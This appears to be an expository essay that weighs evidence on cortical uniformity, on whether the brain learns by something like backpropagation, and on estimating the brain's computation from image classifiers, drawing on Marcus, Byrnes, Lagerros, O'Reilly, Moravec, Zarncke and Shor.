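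Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested whether the animals could use these signals in a second experiment, published the same year. They redirected the visual input in only one half of the brain, and trained the ferrets to respond in one way to light and in another to sound. When shown lights in the part of the visual field that only the redirected pathway covered, the ferrets responded as they had learned to respond to light. The animals could also distinguish striped patterns through this pathway, though they needed coarser stripes than with normal vision.

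So the input changed both the circuit and what the animal could do with it. We would expect this if the two areas shared a learning rule, but *How uniform is the neocortex?* considers another explanation, in which the genome contains a separate built-in response for each kind of input. Visual signals would trigger the visual program wherever they arrived, much as a stem cell turns into one tissue or another depending on its surroundings. The ferret results cannot easily rule this out, because every ferret's genome already provides for vision.

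Marcus and his co-authors add three caveats in a companion paper, *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014). The experiments involved only primary sensory areas, which might share a pattern-recognition method that the frontal cortex doesn't use. The auditory cortex kept some of its original properties, and the resulting vision had defects. The growing fibres also relied partly on chemical signals shared by the visual and auditory areas, and these signals might not guide visual fibres into areas such as the prefrontal cortex. As of 2014, Marcus and his co-authors knew of no published experiment that had redirected vision to such a different area.

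### The visual cortex of people born blind

People born blind use their visual cortex to read Braille and, in some cases, to echolocate, which means judging objects by their echoes. Brain scans show that the visual cortex is active during these tasks, but not that it contributes to them. In 1997, Leonardo Cohen and colleagues tested whether it does by disrupting the visual cortex with magnetic pulses while people identified Braille or raised letters by touch. People who had been blind from an early age made more errors. The same pulses did not impair touch in sighted people.

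Braille is only about two centuries old, so evolution cannot have produced a circuit specifically for reading it. *How uniform is the neocortex?* therefore takes the ability to read it as evidence of general-purpose processing. The essay also describes a man who lost the left half of his brain at the age of five, yet had above-average intelligence and finished college. His case is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two halves of the brain have largely matching areas, and those on the right may mainly have taken over from their counterparts on the left.

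Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argue in *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023) that in such cases, an area that appears to take on a new function is usually strengthening a capacity it already had. Connections from other senses may be present but weak in everyone, and have more effect when the main input is missing. They also argue that even early in development, a piece of cortex cannot take on just any function, because its existing structure limits what it can do.

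If Makin and Krakauer are right, the blindness studies are weaker evidence for a powerful common learning rule, because the cortex would not have learned an entirely new kind of processing. But a visual area that could already handle touch must be doing something useful for both senses. That fits Mountcastle's original proposal fairly well, because he expected areas to apply similar processing to whatever input they received. It doesn't support extending the proposal beyond the senses to planning or language.

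### The case for many kinds of circuit

Marcus and his co-authors propose that the cortex contains a varied set of building blocks, somewhat like the basic instructions of a computer processor. Their *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a preliminary list of ten computations, including rapid classification, working memory, decision making, putting events in order, and variable binding, which means attaching an item to a role. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" contain the same words, so to tell them apart the brain has to attach "dog" to the role of chaser in the first and the role of chased in the second.

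*Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex*, a talk Marcus (2014) gave that spring, began with five reasons to take the opposing view seriously. Besides the similar anatomy and the ferret experiments, he mentioned that one computational model can often do several tasks, and that hierarchies of feature detectors had succeeded in AI. He also cited work by Sean Hill, Henry Markram and colleagues, who could predict about 75% of the variation in connections from the kinds of cells present. That is good evidence for standard wiring within an area, but they studied only the touch area of rodents.

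His own argument relied partly on the limits of neural networks. Suppose a network learns to copy binary numbers from its input to its output, but trains only on even numbers, which all end in 0. As with the black pixel in the toy classifier, the weights on an input that is always 0 never change, so the network never learns to copy a 1 in the last place. Given 111 (seven), it will probably answer 110 (six). People can work out the rule "repeat what you see" from a few examples and apply it to new ones, so Marcus concluded that some of the brain's circuits must work differently.

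This is evidence about certain artificial networks, and only indirectly about the cortex. Part of the argument is also out of date. Marcus and colleagues wrote in 2014 that deep learning had made little progress in reasoning and natural language understanding. Language models have since become fluent with one learning rule throughout the network, so language no longer seems to require specially designed circuits, although this doesn't show that the brain handles language in the same way.

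Byrnes (2020), in *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity*, tries to explain each of the ten computations with one common algorithm, which builds models that predict its input and one another's activity. Working memory, for example, could just be active models fading slowly. He assigns part of decision making to the basal ganglia, which are outside the cortex. Two of the ten, gain control (adjusting how strongly neurons respond) and the routing of information, are poor evidence of differences between areas in any case, because Marcus and colleagues list them as common across many areas.

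Byrnes accepts that cortical areas differ, but compares the differences to hyperparameters, which are settings that the designer of a learning algorithm chooses in advance, such as the step size of 0.5 in the toy classifier. He also accepts that the genome specifies a rough initial wiring plan. His explanations show only that one algorithm might account for everything on the list, and he tested none of them. He later added a warning that he wrote the post early in his study of neuroscience and that it contains mistakes.

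The biological differences between cortical areas are harder to explain away. Marcus and colleagues report that neurons in the prefrontal cortex have on average up to 23 times as many spines, the small protrusions through which they receive most of their excitatory signals, as neurons in the primary visual areas. The mix of inhibitory neurons also differs. About 75% of those in the primary visual cortex contain the protein parvalbumin, while the most common type in the prefrontal cortex, at about 45%, contains calretinin. In the motor cortex, the dominant local connections run down from layer 2 to layer 5, whereas sensory areas have prominent upward connections from layer 4 to layers 2 and 3.

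Some of these differences fit the comparison with hyperparameters, since a neuron with 23 times as many inputs could still change each of its connections by the same rule. Other differences affect how a circuit responds from moment to moment. At most excitatory connections in the cortex, each signal in a rapid series has less effect than the one before, but at some in the frontal cortex each has more. If three identical signals have effects of 1, 0.7 and 0.5 at one connection and 1, 1.3 and 1.6 at another (invented numbers), the two receiving neurons respond differently to the same message. This is evidence against a common computation in any strict sense, though the connections could still share a rule for long-term learning.

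### Cell atlases and wiring maps

Gene-expression atlases record which genes are active in different parts of the brain. The human atlas that Michael Hawrylycz and colleagues published in 2012 showed that the closer two cortical regions are, the more similar their gene activity. Marcus and colleagues also cite a review of 65 genes that are more active in particular cortical regions, and studies that found an unusually large number of differences in the human frontal lobe, which they interpret as a possible sign of a new kind of computation. But gene activity affects growth, metabolism and much else, so we can't infer what a circuit computes from a difference in gene activity.

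Newer atlases measure gene activity in individual cells. In 2023, Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues used this method to compare eight areas of the human cortex and found the same 24 broad cell types in all of them. The proportions of excitatory neurons varied substantially, and the primary visual cortex again stood out, with an enlarged fourth layer and specialised inhibitory neurons. Having largely the same cell types in different proportions fits a common learning rule with local settings, but an atlas of cell types cannot show how the cells are connected.

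A detailed wiring map can show how much the circuits differ between cortical areas. Marblestone wrote in 2016 that there were "exactly zero" detailed maps of connections across cortical areas. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex with roughly half a billion synapses, the connections between neurons. It covers the primary visual cortex and parts of several neighbouring visual areas, so researchers can use it to compare visual areas with each other, but not with the motor or prefrontal cortex, where Marcus and colleagues expect the largest differences. A map of similar size from 2024 shows part of the human temporal lobe, but comparing it with the mouse map would mix differences between areas with differences between species.

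Even a complete wiring map would show the connections at only one moment. Two areas could be wired differently because they learned from different input by the same rule, or because genes built them differently. To tell which, researchers would need to compare the areas before experience has had much effect, or watch how each area's connections change when both receive the same signals.

### Which reading the evidence supports

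The similar layers and cell types are compatible with all three readings. The neuron counts rule out an identical repeated module but little else. The evidence against a common computation comes mainly from the local connections and from how signals grow stronger or weaker in different areas. A looser version of the idea, in which all the areas do something like prediction, is consistent with this evidence, but so far its physiological support comes mostly from sensory areas.

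The best experimental evidence for a common learning rule comes from the ferret experiments and concerns the primary sensory areas. The studies of blind people add to this evidence only if the visual cortex learned a new kind of processing, which Makin and Krakauer deny. Nobody has done a comparable experiment on the frontal cortex, so the case there relies on similar anatomy and cell types. Because planning and reasoning depend heavily on the frontal areas, this is a serious gap for arguments about AI, whether they conclude that the missing ingredient needs a little compute or a lot.

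Marblestone favours the common interface, the possibility that these experiments test least directly. The ferrets offer some support, since their auditory cortex could use signals that began in the eye. The blind readers do too, since their visual cortex works with information from the fingertips, even if the connections were always there. But areas that share an interface could still run 20 different algorithms.

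## Whether the brain learns the way neural networks do

If the cortex has a common learning rule and AI does not already use it, that rule could be the missing ingredient. Nearly all modern AI learns by gradient descent with backpropagation. Neuroscientists have argued since the 1980s that a brain could not learn this way, but some recent theories and experiments suggest that it does something similar.

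### Finding which connections to blame

The credit assignment problem is to work out how much each connection between neurons contributed to an error. Lagerros's essay *Brains and backprop* gives the example of a monkey that mistakes a stick for a snake. The monkey finds out only that it was wrong, and the fault could lie with neurons that respond to long shapes or with neurons that distinguish wood from skin. The essay puts the number of connections in a human brain at around 10¹⁴.

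In the toy classifier that mistook a cat for a dog, every weight fed directly into a score, so it was easy to work out how each one contributed to the error. This is harder with a layer in between. Suppose a network has one input, two hidden units called A and B, and one output (the numbers are invented). The input is 1, and its connections to A and B have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so A has an activity of 0.6 and B of 0.4. Both are positive, so a common non-linear function that replaces negative values with zero leaves them unchanged. The weight from A to the output is 1.0 and the weight from B is −0.5, so the output is (1.0 × 0.6) − (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4. The correct output is 1, so this is 0.6 too low.

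If error is half the square of this shortfall, gradient descent changes each weight by the step size × the signal at the receiving unit × the activity of the sending unit. At the output, the signal is the shortfall. With a step size of 0.5, the weight from A to the output rises by 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18.

But A and B have no target values, so they have no shortfall of their own. Backpropagation calculates a signal for each by multiplying the output's signal by the weight between that unit and the output. For A this gives 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.6. For B it gives 0.6 × −0.5 = −0.3, which is negative because B lowers the output and should have been less active.

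| Connection | Old weight | Signal at receiving unit | Change | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to A | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.30 | 0.90 |
| Input to B | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.15 | 0.25 |
| A to output | 1.0 | 0.6 | +0.18 | 1.18 |
| B to output | −0.5 | 0.6 | +0.12 | −0.38 |

With the new weights, the output is 0.97. In a deeper network, the same multiplication carries the signals back one layer at a time to the first.

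A cruder method would change one weight slightly, run the network again to see whether the answer improves, and repeat this for every weight. Each correction would take four extra runs here, but 60 million for a network with 60 million weights. Backpropagation gets the same information with about as much computation as two runs. A learning rule that takes a few lines to write down can therefore greatly reduce the compute needed for training.

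### Lagerros's test

Lagerros thought the brain's learning rule mattered because the brain outperformed the deep learning of 2018, used about as much energy as a laptop, and learned from far fewer examples than it has connections. If it did this without backpropagation, evolution had presumably found a better algorithm. If it used backpropagation, evolution and engineers had found the same solution, and deep learning was on the right track. He distinguished four cases and illustrated them with ways of moving around.

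| Backpropagation in biology | Comparison | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Nerve signals faster than light | Unclear; several ingredients may be missing |
| Possible, but evolution could not plausibly produce it | Wheels | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Plausible, but not what the brain does | Wings or fins on humans | An ingredient is probably missing, and human-level AI is further off |
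| What the brain does | Legs | Probably no ingredient is missing, and human-level AI is closer |

Lagerros notes that his argument assumes evolution would have found the best biologically plausible solution available to it. This is a strong assumption, because evolution modifies existing bodies in small steps and can get stuck with a poor design. For example, the nerve that controls a giraffe's larynx runs from the head down to the chest, loops around an artery and climbs back up, although a direct route would be much shorter. The brain could likewise have a worse learning rule than backpropagation, in which case the third row would not point to a missing ingredient. Which rule is best also depends on the hardware, since a rule that suits slow, energy-saving cells working in parallel may be a poor choice for a computer chip.

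If we drop the assumption and rely only on how well the brain performs, it isn't clear that the learning rule explains that performance. A commenter on the essay cited the "poverty of the stimulus", the argument that children hear too few sentences to work out grammar from scratch, so they must have inborn tendencies that help them. If that is right, even proof that children learn by backpropagation would explain little about how they learn to speak. This also weakens the fourth row, because a brain could use backpropagation and still have something else that AI lacks.

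Another commenter objected that backpropagation is only an efficient way to calculate the gradient, which specifies how the error would change with each weight, and that what matters is whether the brain follows the gradient by any method. Lagerros agreed, but knew of no other efficient method that a brain might use. The commenter replied that calculating a gradient amounts to solving a set of linear equations, for which mathematicians have many methods, some of them well suited to parallel systems. In simulations presented by IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, gradient learning arose from simple evolutionary dynamics that never calculated a gradient explicitly, which suggests that such learning could be common in nature.

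So the brain might learn by gradient descent without using backpropagation, and AI would still have the right kind of learning rule. This makes it less likely that the missing ingredient is a learning rule, but it helps little in estimating how much computation learning needs. Changing the weights one at a time also finds the gradient, but it takes millions of times as much computation as backpropagation.

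### The standard objections

*Brains and backprop* also summarises how Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularise backpropagation, replied to the biological objections. One objection is that the brain has no teacher, since most experience comes without a correct answer. Hinton replied that a network can learn by trying to reconstruct its own input, or by predicting part of it from the rest. For example, a reader can guess from "She scromed him with the frying pan" that "scromed" means something unpleasant. Language models have since shown how much a network can learn from prediction alone. There is less evidence that animals learn this way. *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* describes the evidence as a few indirect observations, such as monkey neurons whose responses changed after the animals repeatedly saw images linked in time, without reward.

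Another objection is that neurons send all-or-nothing spikes, while backpropagation needs graded numbers. But a neuron can represent a graded number by how often it fires. An activity of 0.6 could mean a 60% chance of a spike in each short interval. Hinton thought the randomness might even help by keeping a network from memorising its training examples. This gave him the idea for dropout, a method that switches off units at random during training.

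A harder problem is that connections between neurons run one way. In the toy network, the signal for A depends on the weight from A to the output, but a neuron can't send a signal backwards along that connection. The brain has separate connections from later areas back to earlier ones. But to copy backpropagation exactly, each of these would need the same weight as the corresponding forward connection, and nobody knew how the two weights could stay equal. According to Lagerros, this led Hinton to give up on backpropagation in the brain for a decade.

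In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found that the feedback weights did not have to match the forward weights. They sent the error back through fixed, random weights, and the network learned about as well as with ordinary backpropagation. Lagerros adds that something has to keep activity within a normal range and that the feedback has to preserve the sign of each correction. In the toy network, if the feedback weights are 0.7 for A and −0.2 for B, instead of 1.0 and −0.5, one correction still raises the output from 0.4 to 0.83. But if A's feedback weight has the wrong sign, at −0.7, the output falls to 0.33. Over many corrections, the forward weights can adapt to the feedback they receive.

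The review *Local processors* reports that random feedback, target propagation (which gives each layer its own target) and local learning rules have yet to match backpropagation on ImageNet or in large language models. Other candidates include methods that need no backward pass and circuits in which a neuron receives its teaching signal on separate branches, both listed in *Shunting Inhibition and Dendritic Branching Shape Local Credit Assignment* (2026).

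Timing adds a further constraint. *On Biologically Plausible Learning in Continuous Time* (2025) treats ordinary gradient descent and random feedback as special cases of one model. In that model, a connection learns correctly only if its input and the error signal overlap in time. With a constant input, learning weakens in proportion to the error signal's delay. If the input lasts 50 milliseconds and the error signal arrives 40 milliseconds late, the connection learns only about a fifth as much as it would with no delay.

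### Predictive coding

Predictive coding, in which brain areas predict their incoming signals, is another way to get similar corrections. In the toy network, we can fix the output at the right answer, 1, and let the activities of A and B change to reduce two mismatches that count equally. One is between the activities and the values the input predicts for them, 0.6 and 0.4. The other is between the output that A and B predict and 1. A settles at 0.87 and B at 0.27, which are shifts of +0.27 and −0.13. These shifts are smaller than backpropagation's signals of 0.6 and −0.3, but they have the same signs and the same two-to-one proportion.

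*Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop Along Arbitrary Computation Graphs*, a paper from 2020, extended this kind of result from simple layered networks to essentially any network design. The method needs no separate backward pass, but the mismatch at the output still has to influence A and B in proportion to the weights that lead from them, so the problem of matching weights remains. The blog post *Unifying Predictive Coding With Backpropagation*, whose author admits to knowing almost nothing about the mathematics, therefore overstates the result slightly when it says that the method needs no backward transfer of information. The result also shows only what a brain could do. On an ordinary computer, the method takes extra computation, because the activities need many rounds of calculation to settle before the weights can change.

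### O'Reilly's theory

O'Reilly (2026) claims in *This is how the Neocortex Learns* to know which version the brain uses. Most forms of predictive coding need some neurons to represent the error itself, and he sees no good evidence that the cortex has separate neurons for this. In his theory, the same neurons first represent a prediction and then the outcome, and the error is the change in their activity between the two. Hinton had suggested something similar in reply to the objection that one neuron can't represent both a feature and an error.

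The thalamus supplies the two phases. Many fairly weak connections from higher cortical areas produce a prediction in the thalamus. A few very strong connections from lower areas then fire in bursts, every 100 to 200 milliseconds, and impose the actual outcome. The thalamus sends both patterns back to the cortex in turn, and two-way connections spread the change through the network. A full cycle takes about 200 milliseconds.

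Each connection then changes according to the rule

change in weight = (sender × receiver during the outcome) − (sender × receiver during the prediction).

In the toy network, A has an activity of 0.6 and the output goes from a prediction of 0.4 to an outcome of 1. If A stays at 0.6, the rule gives (0.6 × 1) − (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.36. With a step size of 0.5, the weight rises by 0.18, the same amount as with backpropagation. In a network with two-way connections, A's activity would change too, and that change would correct the connections into A.

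In *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* (2026), Jang, Flores and colleagues, including O'Reilly, tested this rule in slices of mouse brain. They stimulated the sending fibres at 25 or 50 pulses per second for 100 milliseconds, then at either rate for another 100 milliseconds, while driving the receiving neuron at a matching low or high level. After ten repetitions, they waited half an hour and measured the strength of the connections.

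| Pulses per second | Predicted effect | Strength afterwards (before = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 25, then 50 | Stronger | 1.42 ± 0.15 |
| 50, then 25 | Weaker | 0.73 ± 0.10 |
| 25 throughout | No change | 1.12 ± 0.15 |
| 50 throughout | No change | 1.09 ± 0.08 |

The main rival is Hebb's rule, which *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) summarises as "neurons that fire together, wire together". Under a standard version of the rule, 50 pulses throughout should have strengthened the connection most. Total activity is hard to square with the clearly opposite effects of the rising and falling patterns, because both contained the same number of pulses. The difference between the rising pattern and the constant 50 is less certain, because at 0.33 it is only about twice its standard error, and each group had about a dozen cells.

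The slices also came from the hippocampus, which O'Reilly does not mention when he presents the experiment as evidence about the neocortex. He attributes the rule to two enzymes that compete at each connection, one responding faster than the other. Jang and colleagues treat this difference in speed as a prediction that still needs testing.

The theory relies even more on an argument from AI. O'Reilly reasons that the cortex must use a learning rule powerful enough for human-level intelligence, that only backpropagation has been shown to be that powerful, and that the cortex must therefore approximate it. His conclusion may be right, but the argument isn't evidence that AI already has the brain's learning rule, because it assumes that engineers have found the only kind of rule that works. He concedes that someone could discover a more powerful rule, but considers this increasingly unlikely.

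He also describes a second, faster kind of learning in the hippocampus and in the output neurons of the cortex. Strong input to a neuron's outer branches can rapidly change its other connections. A trace of recent activity lasts for several seconds, so a later event can still affect what the neuron learns. So even if his theory is right, the brain doesn't learn only through its version of backpropagation.

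### Error signals in living mice

A more direct test is to look for the error signals themselves. This is difficult because nobody knows what each neuron contributes to an ordinary skill. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing what each neuron would contribute. They connected two groups of four or five neurons in each mouse's cortex to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group turned the pattern towards a target angle, which earned a reward, and activity in the other turned it away. All six mice learned the task.

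The researchers compared activity near each neuron's cell body with activity farther out along its dendrites, the branches that receive signals. When the error was shrinking, the dendrites of the helpful neurons were more active than expected from the activity in their cell bodies, and those of the unhelpful neurons were less active. When the error was growing, the pattern reversed. A single signal broadcast to all the neurons would have affected both groups in the same way. When the researchers suppressed activity in the outer dendrites, the tailored signals disappeared and the mice failed to learn properly.

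MIT announced the study's publication in *Nature* in February 2026. Mark Harnett, who led the research, contrasts such signals with chemicals like dopamine, which reach large groups of neurons at once. He calls learning from these chemicals inefficient because every neuron gets the same information.

Backpropagation provides tailored signals, but so do several of its rivals. Unlike in standard backpropagation, the dendrites' signals tracked whether the error was growing or shrinking, not its size. Francioni and colleagues could not tell where the signals came from, or whether the signals changed the connections between neurons or only the neurons' immediate activity. Suppressing the dendrites made the neurons less active overall, which may have contributed to the failure to learn. The chosen neurons controlled the screen directly, like the last layer of a network. The experiment therefore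 did not test whether the brain can pass an error back through several layers, the part of credit assignment that backpropagation is needed for.

### What an answer would settle about cost

If neuroscientists proved that the cortex follows the gradient, AI would need no fundamentally new learning rule to match it, although it might still need other ingredients. We would still know little about the training compute required, because backpropagation determines only the factor of 3 in the formula for it. The total could be small or huge, depending on the network's size, the amount of data and the number of repetitions.

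Proof that the brain uses a different learning rule also wouldn't show whether training with that rule would take more or less compute. A rule that needed ten times as much arithmetic per example but only a thousandth of the examples would cut training compute by a factor of 100. A rule that matched backpropagation's results but needed 100 rounds of settling for each example would take far more compute to run on a computer, even if the brain did the settling quickly and in parallel.

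Research costs would probably change most if the brain turned out not to learn the way neural networks do. Lagerros points out that a promising idea in deep learning can fail completely because of slightly wrong settings or too little compute, so researchers need a reason to persist through many failures. Most of them already work on backpropagation, so confirming that the brain uses it too would change little. Learning that the brain uses something better would give them good reason to spend more on looking for it.

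## Estimating the brain's computation from image classifiers

Even a full account of how the brain learns would not tell us how much computation it does. Several forecasters have tried to estimate that amount from the skill in which machines first seemed to match people, naming the object in a picture. They find a classifier that performs about as well as a piece of the brain, note how much compute it uses, and scale up to the rest:

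brain FLOP/s = FLOP per image × images per second × (neurons in the brain ÷ neurons in the piece).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier uses 10⁹ FLOP per image and processes ten images a second, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If it does the work of 1% of the brain's neurons, the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹² FLOP/s.

The method depends on three premises. The classifier has to do the same job as the tissue, and do it as well. The forecaster has to pick the right tissue for that job. Imitating a neuron elsewhere in the brain also has to take as much computation, on average, as imitating one in that tissue. This last premise implies that planning or conversation takes no more computation per neuron than vision does. The method therefore can't show that the missing ingredient takes little computation to run, because it already assumes that the ingredient adds none per neuron.

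### Moravec's filters

Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford University, made an early version of this calculation in July 1976. He was programming a vehicle to find its way around obstacles with a television camera, and the program took several minutes to process each picture. Moravec (1978) concluded in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that the computers of the time were 100,000 to a million times too slow to match the nervous system at tasks like seeing.

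No program could recognise objects as well as a person, so Moravec based his estimate on a simple filter that brings out edges by subtracting the local average from each point of a picture. About a million nerve fibres run from the eye to the brain, and he treated their signals as a picture of a million pixels. He assumed that the visual cortex is a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that applies one filter, and that the eye handles ten pictures a second. Human vision would then apply 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 filters a second. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, took 160 seconds to apply one, so matching human vision would take 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million PDP-10s. He cut this to about 100,000 because a program doesn't have to apply every filter to every part of every picture.

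He also made an estimate for the whole nervous system that didn't depend on vision. If 40 billion neurons can each switch on or off a thousand times a second, they produce 4 × 10¹³ bits a second. He called this about a million times the PDP-10's maximum, but his figure of 8.5 million bits a second for the PDP-10 gives a ratio of nearly five million.

Moravec expected that within about ten years, a million dollars would buy enough computing power to match a human. He thought the shortage of power was a major reason for AI's slow progress, and compared the field to early attempts at flight: "With enough power anything will fly."

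Two decades later, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected the necessary hardware to be available in cheap machines in the 2020s. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, explains that Moravec's later estimates start from the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec estimated that each of the retina's million output cells needs 100 calculations to detect an edge or a movement, and does this ten times a second, for a total of 10⁹ calculations a second. The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina. Moravec rounded this to 100,000 and multiplied, which gives 10¹⁴ calculations a second for the whole brain.

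In 2020, a single V100 graphics processor could perform about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost around $10,000, so the hardware forecast was fairly good, if $10,000 counts as cheap. But nobody had a program that made a V100 as capable as a person, so either the estimate was too low or speed was not the only thing missing.

### Zarncke's estimate

Zarncke (2022), in *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, compared the primary visual cortex (V1) with CoAtNet-7, one of the most accurate image classifiers of the time. He puts V1 at 280 million neurons. CoAtNet-7 has 2.5 billion parameters and uses 2.6 × 10¹² FLOP per image, so processing ten images a second takes 2.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. The whole brain has 86 billion neurons, 307 times as many as V1, so scaling by neuron count gives 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

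That multiplication treats every neuron in the brain like a neuron in V1. Cortical uniformity gives some reason to do so, but only within the cortex. Carlsmith reports that the cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons but only about 10% of its mass, and uses less than 10% of its energy. Its most common cells also have comparatively few connections. If we count only the cortex's 16 billion neurons, the multiplier falls from 307 to 57 and the estimate falls to about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

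### Bees in a maze

A bee's brain is small enough that existing models already use a similar amount of compute. Ajeya Cotra, who bases her estimates of AI training costs partly on the brain's compute, had written that vision models were roughly comparable to bees in both capability and compute. Eleni Shor, an intern at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, checked this claim in *How Does Bee Learning Compare with Machine Learning?* (2021) by quantifying both sides of the comparison.

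The bees' results come from an experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. A bee entered a maze and saw a sample picture in the first chamber. From the second chamber, it could see four pictures at the back of the third. Each picture had a tube beside it, but only the tube beside the matching picture led to sugar solution. Over three days, with about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees learned to choose the picture identical to the sample. In a later test, none of the pictures was identical to the sample, and the bee had to choose one of the same kind: a star-shaped flower, a circular flower, a plant stem or a landscape.

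The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They had scored about the same when the right picture was identical to the sample. Shor therefore blames their mistakes more on their eyesight than on their ability to learn, and estimates that they saw each picture at a resolution of only 20 by 20 pixels.

The model in the comparison classified 32-by-32-pixel photographs into five categories with 72.8% accuracy after seeing one labelled example of each category. Shor estimated that bees would be right about 55% of the time with five choices instead of four, so the model was more accurate, although its photographs may have been easier to tell apart. It used about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP per photograph.

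Shor estimated how many FLOP/s a computer would need to imitate a bee's brain, using Carlsmith's middle values for human neurons. Imitating the brain's billion connections takes 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, at 0.3 signals a second per connection and 10 FLOP per signal. Determining when its million neurons fire takes another 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, at 10⁴ FLOP/s per neuron. About a third of the total, or 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, is for the mushroom bodies, which handle much of the bee's vision and learning. Shor allowed five seconds for the choice, so the mushroom bodies' share comes to 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, or 1,000 times as much as the model used.

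The five seconds are a guess, and the result is proportional to them. If a bee needs only half a second to recognise the right picture, the ratio drops from 1,000 to 100.

In a comment on Shor's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that the comparison favoured the model. Bees also use their eyesight to detect movement and judge distance, while the model needs only the features that help with classification. Bees can probably also handle a wider range of images, such as stylised drawings. And a bee might recognise the right picture 90% of the time but land on it only 60% of the time, because it sometimes wants to do something else. Another commenter doubted the point about drawings, recalling that bees were bad at abstract shapes, but Shor sided with Shah. In one experiment, bees judged whether abstract figures were symmetrical with about 85% accuracy.

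Taken at face value, Shor's ratio suggests that an AI able to transform the world would need a thousandth of the human brain's compute. Shah guessed a twentieth, which he called a wild guess. He expected such an AI to need a fairly broad understanding of the world, so the gap between it and a human would be much smaller than the gap between an image classifier and a bee. Shor advised against relying heavily on the thousandfold difference, which is not much larger than the uncertainty in Carlsmith's figures.

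### What labelling a picture leaves out

Zarncke noticed a similar problem after he had collected most of his data. CoAtNet-7 labels one still image of 512 by 512 pixels. The visual system combines blurred fragments from successive eye movements into a stable picture, follows objects as they move, and builds something like a three-dimensional model of the scene. In 2022, he judged that no algorithm came close to people at these tasks and concluded that his starting assumption had failed. He had also looked for a comparison in hearing, but speech recognition still did worse than humans when several people spoke at once.

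The number of rods, the cells that detect dim light, is on his list but matters less than it seems to, because the retina condenses their signals before they leave the eye. He points out that the eye has 120 million rods, about 460 times the number of pixels in the classifier's image. But the million fibres that Moravec counted carry only about four times as many signals as the image has pixels, or eight times for both eyes.

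The two systems differ much more in what they do. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Kate Storrs, June 11, 2020* (2020), the vision scientist Kate Storrs says that people can do far more with their eyesight than name the most prominent thing in a picture. People see a space they can move through, with objects that have depth, material and possible uses. Storrs suspects that the brain names objects only after it has built this description of the scene. A person who has seen tens of thousands of chairs can recognise a new one as a chair and also see what is particular about it. She adds that human vision is less rich than it feels, because we don't see sharply or in colour at the edges of our view. The brain may therefore take shortcuts too.

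According to Shor, Carlsmith estimated that image classification needs between 0.3% and 10% of the visual cortex. If the same range applies to V1, a classifier matches only that share of V1's work, so we have to divide the estimate by that share. The estimate for the cortex then rises from 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to 1.5 × 10¹⁶ at 10% and 5 × 10¹⁷ at 0.3%. The result depends heavily on this share, which nobody has measured, and the figures used here are guesses.

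Even for the retina, which neuroscientists understand much better, forecasters can disagree about what counts as the same job. Moravec's 10⁹ calculations a second cover the detection of edges and movement, but the retina also anticipates motion and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements, among other things. Two newer neural networks were built to predict the electrical signals that individual retinal cells send to the brain. Carlsmith calculates that covering the whole retina with these networks would take about 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Scaling the three retinal estimates up to the whole brain by weight, volume, neurons, connections or energy use gives anything from 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith considers the high figures weak evidence, because he doesn't know how much of each network could serve many cells at once, and because predicting the signals exactly may take far more computation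 than doing the retina's job.

The opposite mistake is to choose a task that the brain does very inefficiently. Adding two six-digit numbers takes a computer one operation. A person uses a large part of the brain for a couple of seconds, which Shor puts at a few quadrillion FLOP. Scaling up from addition in the same way would imply that the whole brain needs less than one FLOP/s. Evolution did not shape the brain for arithmetic, so a calculator's speed is almost useless for estimating how much computation the brain's other abilities need. Labelling photographs is closer to what vision evolved to do, but it is still an artificial task.

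### Which tissue and which classifier

Zarncke left out the later visual areas, V2 to V5, to keep the estimate conservative and to exclude abilities that classifiers lack. But V1 handles an early stage of vision, and the cells that respond to complex shapes and faces are in much later areas. A classifier turns pixels into a label, so it does some of the work of those later areas. Including them would make the piece of tissue larger and therefore reduce the multiplier. For example, if the relevant tissue had five times as many neurons as V1, the estimate for the cortex would fall from 1.5 × 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁴.

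Some evidence suggests that classifiers and V1 process pictures in similar ways. Carlsmith cites a 2019 study in which the internal activity of a network trained to classify images predicted 51.6% of the explainable variation in the firing of monkey V1 neurons. A three-layer network trained directly on the neurons' activity predicted 49.8%. Both were better than earlier models, but each left about half of that variation unexplained. Open Philanthropy also records Storrs's point that 20% to 30% of V1 neurons do not appear to respond to visual input.

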